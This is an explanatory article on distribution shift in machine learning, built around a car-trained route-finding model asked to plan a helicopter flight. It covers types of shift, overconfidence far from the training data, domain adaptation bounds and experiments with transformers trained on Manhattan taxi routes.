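# Distribution shift and the road-map model asked to route a helicopter

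## What distribution shift is, and the helicopter example

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Models learn regularities from examples, and a regularity that holds in those examples may not hold elsewhere. Almost every model in use encounters some distribution shift. The shift is often harmless but sometimes makes the model useless, and the output can look equally tidy in both cases.

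Suppose a company trains a route-finding model on a few million car journeys. The model takes a start and a destination and returns a sequence of road segments, and drivers find it very good. When a helicopter pilot asks it for a route, it still returns a sequence of road segments. This is to be expected, because the road-map model has only processed car journeys. The example is useful because the fault is easy to see. Real cases tend to be subtler. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists as one cause of distribution shift importing a car designed for American roads into Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected.

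### What a model learns from examples

The road-map model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input x (a start and a destination) with the right answer y (the route a driver should take). During training, a computer runs the model on x, measures the mismatch between the result and y as a number called the loss, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times across all the journeys. Nobody writes down what a road is for, or that the traveller has wheels. Every journey in the data is made on wheels, so the data contain nothing that would teach the model what to do without them.

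In symbols, for a model f and a loss function ℓ, training tries to make this average small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk and distinguishes it from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of requests. The company cares about the risk, but it can compute only the average over the journeys it has.

To get from one to the other, engineers hold some journeys back from training and test the model on them. If it gets 95 per cent of 10,000 held-back journeys right, the standard error of that figure is about 0.2 percentage points. The company can then be fairly sure the model will also get close to 95 per cent of the next 10,000 requests right, provided that those requests come from the same distribution as the held-back journeys. A test on ten million journeys would shrink the sampling error to almost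 nothing, but it would not show whether future requests will come from that distribution. Developers often assume that they will. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual practice of treating training, test and run-time data as draws from one distribution, which they call the "closed-world assumption".

*Dive into Deep Learning* gives two anecdotes in which the assumption fails. The first, a firsthand account, is about a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men's blood was hard to get, so the start-up used samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, but it would have done so by age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol. In the second, a company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from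 the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture. Neither anecdote includes figures, but the mechanism is clear enough. The test data shared the peculiarity of the training data, so no test score could have exposed it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and right answers differs between training, P_train(x, y), and use, P_use(x, y). Each distribution gives the probability that request x turns up and that y is the right answer to it. This definition is very broad, and a shift that meets it may or may not make the model worse.

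To say more, one has to ask which part of the distribution moved. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students have learned, starts from the fact that a joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer, given the input x. Three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

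In covariate shift, the frequency or kind of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer to each input, P(y | x), stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) Suppose most of the training journeys were weekday commutes, and in August people want to go to the beach. The mix of requests is new, but the best road from a given suburb to a given beach hasn't changed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example involving traffic lights, in which a neural network takes the number of vehicles in each lane as input and the volume of traffic drifts from its level during training.

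In label shift, the frequency of the right answers, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a pedestrian detector that a company moves to a country with more pedestrians. A routing example is a model that uses a phone's location trace to predict which road its owner drove on. Suppose a motorway and a service road run side by side, and a blurred trace fits both equally well. If 90 per cent of the drivers in training took the motorway, "motorway" is the best guess for a blurred trace. Roadworks then push 70 per cent of drivers onto the service road. Traces from each road look the same as before, but the best guess for a blurred trace is now "service road".

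This hardly matters for the road-map model. Each car request has one correct route, and *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that when the input fully determines the answer, the covariate-shift assumption also holds. If twice as many correct routes suddenly cross a certain bridge, only the mix of requests has changed.

Concept shift is especially troublesome because it changes the right answer to the same input, so P(y | x), which the model was supposed to learn, is no longer the same. For example, when a city makes a street one-way, a route that was correct may become illegal. After the midair collision of January 29, 2025 between an airliner and an Army Black Hawk helicopter, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) redrew its helicopter chart for the Washington area. Helicopter Route 4, which the Black Hawk was following, no longer exists, and the FAA has modified Route 1 and several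 others, according to Thurber (2026), in *FAA Publishes New D.C.-area Helicopter Route Charts*. A route finder that had learned from Washington helicopter flights before the accident would still recommend Route 4 for the same pairs of start and destination.

Terminology varies across the literature. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* counts a change as concept drift only if P(x) stays the same, and Hodge and colleagues define concept shift the same way, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, does not require anything to stay the same. The looser definition is more practical because when the answers change, the mix of requests usually changes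 too. For example, helicopter pilots do not want to go to the same places as commuters.

It also matters a great deal for the helicopter whether the inputs have moved outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that have a non-zero probability under it. A beach trip in August lies inside the support even if such trips were rare in training, while a trip on an island from which the company has no journey data lies outside it.

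A standard correction for covariate shift works only for inputs that appear in the training data. If beach trips made up 1 per cent of the training requests and make up 5 per cent in use, the company can count each beach trip in its data five times, and the average loss then estimates the loss in use. In general, the weight on input x is P_use(x) / P_train(x). The company has no island journeys to reweight, so P_train(x) is zero for the island and the ratio is infinite, as *Dive into Deep Learning* warns.

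Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, and in-distribution otherwise. Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no generally agreed precise definition of OOD. An OOD input can look ordinary. For example, a single beach trip from the August distribution is indistinguishable from a beach trip in the training data. Sinha and colleagues also note that a model can do badly on rare in-distribution inputs, even when training and use have identical distributions, because a finite data set contains so few of them.

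### The estuary

In the example, towns A and B face each other across an estuary, 12 km apart. No road crosses the water between them. The road from A runs 30 km inland to a bridge at C, then another 30 km out to B.

Helicopters may not enter the airspace within 4 km of the midpoint between towns A and B. The permitted flight therefore goes around it, through a waypoint W that is 10 km from each town and 8 km to one side of the midpoint. Both legs pass 4.8 km from the midpoint, so they clear the restricted airspace by 800 metres. The helicopter cruises at 200 km/h.

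| Route from A to B | Distance | Flying time | For a helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the road, by the bridge at C | 60 km | 18 minutes | permitted, slow |
| Straight across the estuary | 12 km | 3.6 minutes | forbidden |
| Through waypoint W | 20 km | 6 minutes | permitted, the right answer |

Someone asks the road-map model for a route from A to B, and it returns the 60 km route by the bridge. For a car this is correct, since there is no other road. For the helicopter it is a legal but poor answer. If both legs of the road are straight, they stay nearly 6 km from the centre of the restricted circle, but following them takes the pilot three times the necessary flying time. If the loss is the number of minutes wasted compared with the permitted flight, the same output has a loss of 12 for the pilot and 0 for a driver, who has no choice but the road.

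The result can get worse even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the stretch from A to C goes through a hill in a tunnel. The route is still as good for the car, but for the helicopter it is now impossible rather than slow, so the failure can't be measured in wasted minutes. Hodge and colleagues mention a self-driving car that goes through a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed. A sensible system should cope with that change of surroundings when directing a car, but a helicopter couldn't follow the same updated directions.

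Flying in a straight line would take 3.6 minutes but violate restricted airspace. Many people would suggest it as the fix, since a helicopter doesn't need roads. The right answer is neither the road route nor the straight line, and finding W requires information that has nothing to do with roads.

### What road data leave out

The FAA's *ENR 3.4 Helicopter Routes* describes the charts that the agency publishes for helicopter pilots in busy areas. They show helicopter routes, maximum altitudes at specific points along them, several classes of heliport with their radio frequencies and lighting, navigation aids, and obstructions. A record of car journeys contains none of this, because drivers don't need to know their height above the ground, where they could land, or which masts are in the flight path.

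Road maps also omit airspace. The FAA's *Helicopter Route Chart Program*, the order that governs how the agency draws up helicopter charts, requires recommended altitudes to avoid restricted and military airspace that pilots may enter only with prior clearance. It also instructs chart makers to take care that helicopters avoid the wake turbulence of large aircraft, and to base changes of altitude on a descent of 250 to 350 feet per nautical mile. Weather and fuel depend on the individual flight, so even a perfect chart could not settle them. The order calls for routes that refer to objects pilots can readily identify from the air in visual conditions, which is no help in fog. And unlike a driver, who can pull over when fuel runs low, a pilot needs enough to arrive and some in reserve in case the landing site turns out to be unusable.

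The right route is therefore less strictly defined for a helicopter than for a car. According to the order, following a charted route is normally voluntary, although controllers may assign one. The FAA publishes charts for only nine areas, from Boston to the US Gulf Coast, and, according to its *Helicopter Route Charts* page, updates them every 56 days. The estuary example has a single permitted flight to keep the arithmetic simple. In actual airspace, a pilot would have several acceptable routes and a larger number of unacceptable ones.

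Published helicopter routes often follow roads, which complicates the example. Pilots navigate by what they can see, the FAA's charts show roads as landmarks for that purpose, and flying over a busy road also keeps noise away from homes. A flyer by the Professional Helicopter Pilots Association (2014) sets out noise-abatement routes around Los Angeles. Its instructions for Van Nuys Airport are to fly directly over streets or railway tracks and to follow the curvature of the streets without cutting corners. The routes at Long Beach Airport run along Downey Avenue to the north, Redondo Avenue to the south, and Wardlow Road to the east and west. The flyer is more than ten years old and is marked as not for navigation, so the details may have changed, but it is strong evidence that helicopter routes can coincide with roads.

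So a road answer can be right by accident. If asked for a helicopter route out of Van Nuys, the road-map model might well return the correct street, bends included. The line would look perfect on a map, but the answer would still lack the altitude, which the flyer gives as 1,300 feet above sea level. Someone who tried the model on a handful of Los Angeles requests could easily and wrongly conclude that it had learned something about helicopters. The estuary example would reveal the mistake, because there the road and the flight path share only their two ends.

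### Three ways to ask for a helicopter route

The kind of distribution shift the helicopter request represents depends on what the request contains. A model's operating context is the set of conditions under which people use it, including facts that its input may not record. The type of vehicle is one of those facts, and the input can include or omit it in different ways.

Suppose first that the input has room only for a start and a destination, so the pilot enters A and B as a driver would. This is a hidden-context request. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used "hidden context" to mean an unrecorded circumstance that changes the right answer. They note that "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Their practical case was a system that learned to move work away from overloaded computers. It had data on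 the lengths of the queues but not on the kind of work in them, which affected whether a given queue meant overload. Similarly, the pilot's input (A, B) is familiar but the right answer has changed, so this is concept shift. Sinha and colleagues identify this cause of concept shift as a change between training and use in important features that nobody observes.

Suppose one in ten requests for a route from A to B now comes from a helicopter pilot. In training, the road was always the right answer. In use, it is right with probability 0.9, and the flight through W is right with probability 0.1. A model that receives only A and B and returns one route can therefore be right at most 90 per cent of the time, however large it is and however long the company trains it. Always returning the road wastes 1.2 minutes per request on average, while always returning W gives drivers a flight route in nine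 requests out of ten. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for cases like this by treating the right answer as a draw from a distribution that depends on x, which leaves room for hidden factors. Older theory assumed a single fixed answer for each x.

If the customers all change from drivers to pilots while the start and destination pairs keep their old frequencies, every answer for A to B is wrong and the inputs show no sign of it. *Dive into Deep Learning* has a similar example with a classifier for cats and dogs: if the labels all swap while the pictures stay the same, no one can detect the change from the pictures alone. Learning a reliable classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions relate, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* says the same about predicting the new answers. The limit comes from what the data contain,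 so better software can't remove it.

The input could also include a third field, for the vehicle. The company's records have such a field, but it read "car" in every row because every journey came from a car. The pilot submits A, B and "helicopter". This constant-field request is covariate shift, because the rule that leads from start, destination and vehicle to the right route hasn't changed, but the input has. The new input lies outside the support, since P_train(x) is zero for every x that contains "helicopter". A person who reads the request sees the problem instantly, but the model can't, because a field that never varies in training has no relation to the answers that training could pick up. The model returns a route anyway, because it can't return anything else. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the ingredients that a model needs in order to work under changed conditions. One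 is that the new task should not require unconstrained prediction in a region about which the training data hold no information, and the constant-field request does require it.

Removing the vehicle field turns the covariate shift into a concept shift, even though the pilot, the helicopter and the estuary are the same as before. The kind of shift depends partly on the world and partly on how someone designed the input form, so we can't identify it without knowing what the model receives. This matters in practice because software could at least in principle detect that the word "helicopter" is new if the form has a vehicle field, but has nothing new to detect if the field is missing.

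Finally, the pilot may type a free-text request: "Find me a helicopter route from A to B." The decisive word, "helicopter", is in the input, so this too is covariate shift, but its severity depends on the model's training text. If the training sentences all came from drivers, the word never occurred and the request falls outside the support, much as with the constant field. If the model was trained on a broad collection of text, the word appeared many thousands of times, in news reports, novels and flight manuals. The request is then an ordinary sentence, and only its frequency has changed. This doesn't settle whether any of that text would lead the model to W.

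A free-text request can still become a hidden-context request. A company might well keep its road-map model and put a language component in front of it to extract a start and a destination from the pilot's sentence. If the component passes on only A and B, the model that computes the route never receives the word "helicopter", even though the pilot typed it.

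## Why the model answers a question it was not trained for

The road-map model is a function, so it returns a value for every input it accepts. It does not test whether the request makes sense unless someone adds a check. This explains why the pilot gets an answer, but not why the answer is a road or why the model may assign it a high probability.

### Outputs limited to roads

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a classifier as a function that assigns one class, from a finite set, to every possible version of an object. Its example predicts heart disease from a patient's cholesterol level. With a single measurement, the classifier is a threshold: everyone on one side gets "healthy" and everyone on the other gets "disease". If a typing error multiplies the measurement by a hundred, the patient still gets a prediction, because every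 number lies on one side or the other.

A route finder can work in much the same way. In one simple design, the model builds a route one road segment at a time. At each junction it computes a score, called a logit, for every segment that leaves the junction. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores f into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

Suppose two roads leave town A, one inland to the bridge and the other along the shore to a dead end. If the model scores them 4 and 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. These add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so no probability is left for flying towards waypoint W. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6 and −9 give the same probabilities as 4 and 1, so if an unfamiliar request lowered every score by ten points, the probabilities would not change.

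W is a point in the air, and the model can only return sequences of road segments. The pilot's loss of 12 minutes is therefore the minimum over all parameter values, regardless of the model's size. Training on helicopter flights would not lower this minimum unless the company also changed the output format.

A model that returns pairs of coordinates, or ordinary text, can express W, though it may not return it. Kouw and Loog use "domain adaptation" for cases in which the possible inputs and outputs stay the same and only the probabilities change, and "transfer learning" for the general case, in which those inputs and outputs may change too. A switch from road segments to waypoints is transfer learning, so results about domain adaptation don't directly apply to it.

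A smaller change would be to add one more output, "no suitable road", but training on car journeys alone would teach the model not to use it. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient of the loss with respect to an output's score is the probability the model gave that output, minus 1 if the output was correct. "No suitable road" is never correct in the company's data, so its gradient is always positive and every training step pushes its score down.

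### A vehicle field that never varied

In a constant-field request the model does receive the vehicle, as a number. Suppose the company codes it with an indicator x_h that is 0 for a car and 1 for a helicopter. Every training example then has x_h = 0. In the simplest case, the score of a road segment is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant b, the intercept:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_h x_h + b

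To adjust the weight w_h, the computer needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w_h changes. By the chain rule, this is

∂ℓ/∂w_h = (∂ℓ/∂f) · x_h

The first factor depends on how wrong the score was. The second is 0 for every car journey, so the product is 0 however wrong the model was. After several million car journeys, w_h still has its initial value, and training on more of them would not change it. The same formula holds in a network with many layers if f stands for the value of a unit in the first layer. The later layers change during training, but they adjust to a first layer to which the indicator contributes nothing.

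Engineers usually start weights at small random values. Say w_h is −0.2 for the inland road and +0.1 for the shore road. When the pilot's request sets x_h to 1, the scores of 4 and 1 become 3.8 and 1.1, and the probability of the inland road drops from 0.953 to 0.937. The pilot still gets the inland road. At a junction where the two scores were less than 0.3 apart, a shift of this size could reverse their order, and the pilot would get a different road from the driver. That difference would come from the random starting values and would vary between training runs, though someone comparing the two routes might think the model had adjusted for the helicopter.

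Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If no gradient counteracts the shrinking, each step replaces w_h with (1 − ηβ)w_h, where η is the learning rate and β is the decay coefficient. If η is 0.1 and β is 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps less than 1 per cent of it remains. A helicopter request then gets almost exactly the same scores as a car request. This is more predictable than a random shift but no safer, because the pilot gets a route meant for a car, which may include tunnels.

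Other ways of coding the field fail differently. The company could use two indicators, one for "car" and one for "helicopter". The car indicator is 1 in every example, so its weight receives the same gradient as the intercept b. If both start at zero, plain gradient descent keeps them equal, and each ends up as half of the score's constant term. A helicopter request sets the car indicator to 0, which removes that half. If the company instead uses a single number, 1 for a car and 2 for a helicopter, a helicopter request doubles the contribution of that field's weight. In both cases the scores may change a lot, by an amount unrelated to flying.

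The same problem can occur with words. A language model typically stores a list of numbers for each word and looks up that list when the word appears in the input. If "helicopter" never appears in the training text, no training example uses its list as an input, and the gradient through that lookup is zero. This reasoning no longer applies once the field varies in the training data or the word appears there. One helicopter journey would normally give w_h a non-zero gradient, though it would hardly be enough to set w_h correctly.

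### Straight lines beyond the data

The constant-field request differs from a car request in one number, which is 1 instead of 0. Other helicopter requests may be far from anything in the training data. An oil platform 200 km offshore, for example, has coordinates that no car journey could have. Faulty software can also produce distant inputs. If a form sends metres to a model trained on kilometres, every coordinate is 1,000 times too large.

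In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a result about such inputs for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. They define "confidence" as the largest softmax probability.

The proof starts from the fact that such a network computes a piecewise affine function. For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. While that pattern stays fixed, each layer just multiplies its input by constants and adds constants, so the whole network does too, and each score has the form f_k(x) = v_k·x + c_k. The constants change when a unit switches on or off. A finite number of units has finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own constants. With one input, the function's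 graph is a chain of straight lines, and with two it is a surface made of flat facets.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so the path can't leave a region and come back later. Because there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every score is a straight-line function of α. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1.

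The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region that extends to infinity. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope along a few exceptional ones.

Suppose there are two classes, and at distance a from the origin one score exceeds the other by 0.5a. The model's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5a)), which is 0.731 at a = 2, 0.993 at a = 10, and 0.99995 at a = 20. Suppose also that the training data all lie within a distance of 2, where the model is far from certain. Then no journey in the data supports the confidence of 0.993 at a = 10. The model gets that figure by extending a line whose slope it fitted closer to the origin, if it fitted the slope at all.

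Dividing all scores by a constant called the temperature, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect to larger values of a. With a temperature of 10, the difference in the example becomes 0.05a, and the confidence reaches 0.993 at a = 100 instead of a = 10.

Hein and colleagues also measured how far from the training data an input has to be before a network becomes highly confident. They took images of random noise, multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which the confidence reached 99.9 per cent. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the enlarged images had pixel values outside the valid range for an image. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, the networks still gave more than 95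 per cent confidence to between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the images. Networks given extra training to produce low confidence on noise mostly needed larger factors, about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits. But the median stayed at 9.9 for the network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

A model can learn from examples without becoming more confident far from them. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes a term to the scores that shrinks rapidly with distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every score is close to 0, and Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities become nearly equal. The rising confidence is a property of functions made of straight pieces, and an engineer can choose another kind.

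The theorem does not cover many current networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that it does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each input. This keeps the scores within fixed limits, so the gap between two classes cannot grow indefinitely. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normally include a step of this kind. The limits may still be wide enough to allow high confidence, since a difference of 5 between two scores is enough for a confidence of 0.993. Batch normalisation, a similar technique, does not limit the scores in this way because it rescales with statistics from the training data, and a new input can lie far outside those statistics.

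The theorem also does not cover unfamiliar inputs that are not far from the training data, such as the constant-field request. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, the normally trained digit network had an average confidence of 0.991 on new digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on pictures of clothing. It was less confident on letters and clothing than on digits, but 0.654 is still high for clothing, since none of the network's ten classes was correct and equal probabilities would have given 0.1.

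Rashid and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They add an extra output for unfamiliar inputs, whose score grows with the square of the network's internal values, while the ordinary scores grow only in proportion to those values. In the two-class example, if the ordinary scores are 0.5a and 0 and the extra score is 0.01a², the extra score is the highest when a is above 50. At a = 10 it has hardly any effect, and the original class still has a probability of 0.976. For unfamiliar inputs at moderate distances, the researchers train the extra output on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. The road-map company would need similar training examples, such as requests that no road can satisfy.

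### When the right answers change

In a hidden-context request, only the right answer has changed, and domain adaptation theory gives a way to measure how much that matters.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) examines when a classifier trained in one setting, the source, should do well in another, the target. Here the source is car requests and the target is helicopter requests. The paper's main result is for questions with two possible answers, so routing has to become a yes/no question, such as whether the right route uses the road from A to C. One could ask the same about every segment on the map. This leaves out part of the pilot's problem, since a model could correctly answer "no" for every road and still not supply a route.

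Let h be a model, and let H be the set of all models that training could choose from. Write ε_S(h) for the share of car requests that h gets wrong and ε_T(h) for the share of helicopter requests. The result is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is the familiar one, which the company can estimate from held-back car journeys.

The second term is half of the divergence d(S, T), which Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. Any two models in H disagree with each other at some rate on car requests and at some rate on helicopter requests. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models in H. It matters because if two models agree on every car request but disagree on many helicopter requests, the car data give no way to choose between them. Calculating the divergence requires only the requests, not the right answers to them.

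The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single model in H achieves. It is small if some model in H does well in both settings. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, call it a measure of the capacity to adapt.

The proof is short. Let h* be the model that achieves λ, and write ε_S(h, h*) and ε_T(h, h*) for the rates at which h and h* disagree in the two settings. If h is wrong about a helicopter request, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. Therefore

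ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The definition of the divergence implies that ε_T(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T). Two models can disagree on a car request only if at least one is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

The table applies it to three changes, for a model that is wrong on 2 per cent of car requests.

| Change | ½ d(S, T) | λ | Limit on the new error |
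|---|---|---|---|
| Beach trips rise from 1 to 5 per cent of car requests | at most 0.04 | near 0 | about 0.06 |
| Constant-field requests | 1 | can be 0 | 1.02 |
| Hidden-context requests whose right answers always differ | 0 | 1 | 1.02 |

The bound is useful for the beach trips. Only 4 per cent of the requests have changed in kind, so the rate at which any two models disagree can rise by at most 4 percentage points. The company can expect an error of at most about 6 per cent if some model in H does well on both mixes. A limit of 1.02 is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

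For constant-field requests limited to journeys from A to B, one model always answers "yes" to the question about the road to C. Another answers "yes" if the vehicle field reads "car" and "no" otherwise. They agree on every car request and disagree on every helicopter request, so the divergence has its largest possible value, 2. The second model is right in both settings, so λ is 0 if H contains it. Both models fit the car journeys equally well, but training will tend to produce the first if w_h starts near zero or weight decay shrinks it.

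For hidden-context requests the proof goes the other way. Assume that pilots ask for the same pairs of places as drivers, in the same proportions. Any two models then disagree equally often in both settings, because they receive identical inputs, and the divergence is 0. Now take a request to which the right answer is "yes" for a driver and "no" for a pilot. A model that can't see the vehicle gives one answer to both, so it is wrong for exactly one of them. If q is the share of requests whose right answers differ, then for every model h

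ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ q

The smallest possible sum, λ, is therefore at least q. If the right answers always differ, the two errors add up to exactly 1 for every model, so λ is 1. A model that is wrong for 2 per cent of drivers is then wrong for 98 per cent of pilots, and any improvement for drivers makes it worse for pilots by the same amount.

This result holds for any method that returns one fixed answer for each input, and it does not depend on the theory of neural networks. Even if the correct answers for drivers and pilots differ for only 30 per cent of requests, the same model is wrong for at least 28 per cent of pilots. If one request in ten comes from a pilot and the rest come from drivers, λ is at least 0.1 for the journey from A to B, which corresponds to the 90 per cent ceiling on accuracy for a mixed group of customers.

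*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with an example how deleting information can create the problem. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. The target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. A rule that answers "yes" only between −½ and 1½ is right for both sets. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, so the divergence between them is 0. But the right answer is now "yes" in the upper half of the range for source inputs and in the lower half for target inputs, so any rule's error rates on the two sets add up to 1.

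Zhao and colleagues addressed a popular family of methods that process the inputs until source and target look alike, in the hope that a model trained on one will work on the other. Such methods, like leaving the vehicle off the input form, reduce the divergence but can raise λ without anyone noticing.

The bound also extends beyond yes/no questions. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a version of the divergence for arbitrary loss functions. According to Redko and colleagues, the resulting bound requires a loss that has an upper limit, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The absolute difference between the travel times of two routes would qualify if the company capped it at, say, an hour. This loss still would not measure everything that matters to the pilot, such as whether a route enters restricted airspace.

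### The guarantee that no longer holds

For car requests, the company has a guarantee that needs few assumptions and doesn't require knowing how the network works or what a road is. Kouw and Loog trace it to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to fall from the expected value in the population it came from. With 10,000 held-back journeys, the error on future car requests will be within 1.4 percentage points of the test error, with at least 95 per cent probability.

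That inequality relates a sample to the population it came from, and Kouw and Loog stress that it does not describe the distance to another population. For helicopter requests, the company has to rely on a bound that contains λ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers for helicopters. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term like this, that source data and unlabelled target requests are not enough to calculate. Without right answers, the company therefore has to assume something about how the two distributions relate. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) covers which assumptions learning needs. Alternatively, the company could collect right answers for helicopter requests and test the model on them. This would restore an ordinary guarantee, although the performance it guaranteed might be terrible.

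The model may still perform well without the guarantee, because the bound is only an upper limit and can be very loose. In practice a company must estimate the divergence from a sample of requests, and Ben-David and colleagues add a further term to the bound for this. The term depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs to which the models in H can give every possible combination of answers. Even for rules that draw a straight line across a map, whose VC dimension is 3, the term is 0.32 with 10,000 requests from each setting. For a large neural network, the term would normally be so large that the bound was useless, even if the two settings were identical.

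When the context is hidden and the answers are opposite, the two errors add up to 1, which proves the failure. The upper bound alone would not prove it. When the answers differ less often, or when the model receives the vehicle as input, the error may be anywhere below that bound. The model may even be right by accident, as it might be for a flight out of Van Nuys.

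## Experiments on models trained to find routes

The error bound is usually too loose to predict how badly a model will do after a change, so researchers have to train a model, change something and count the errors. Several groups have done this with models that find routes. The vehicle stays the same in all of their experiments, so the changes are milder than the one from car to helicopter, but some of the models still fail.

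### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and matched them to a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination, a compass direction for every street along the way, and a marker for the end of the trip. The model learns to predict the next item in the list without ever receiving the map.

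The researchers made three kinds of training data. One uses the shortest path between each pick-up and drop-off point. Another, which they call noisy shortest paths, applies 50 different sets of random street delays to imitate traffic and finds the shortest path under each. The third uses random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. The data sets contain about 120 million, 1.7 billion and 4.7 billion items respectively.

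All three models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time when given pairs of origin and destination that were absent from training. A route was valid if every turn followed a real street and the trip ended at the right place. For the model trained on shortest paths, 97 per cent of the routes were also the shortest possible. A company that ran only this test would conclude that the model had learned Manhattan's street map.

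Two standard checks supported that conclusion. The turn each model rated most likely was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates a fact from a network's internal values, and it identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

A model can nearly always make a legal next move without having learned much. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that can each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

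### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore devised two stricter tests. Suppose a driver at one corner of a city block wants to reach a museum. "East, north" and "north, east" both lead to the opposite corner, and the driver's options from there don't depend on which way the car came. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both histories, and the sequence compression test checks whether it does. The researchers pick an intersection and a destination, and generate two histories for that destination that lead to the intersection. They then sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history, meaning that it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. The model fails if it rejects any of them after the other history.

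Sequence distinction concerns histories that lead to different situations. Say the street north of corner X runs for two blocks, while the street north of corner Y runs for one block and stops at a river. "North" is legal from both corners, so you can't tell them apart by checking only the next turn. "North, north" is legal only from X. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that separate two situations. Recall is the share of real differences that show up in the model's behaviour, and precision is the share of differences in its behaviour that are real.

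A perfect map would score 1 on every test. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on compression, the noisy-path model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. On distinction recall they scored 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00.

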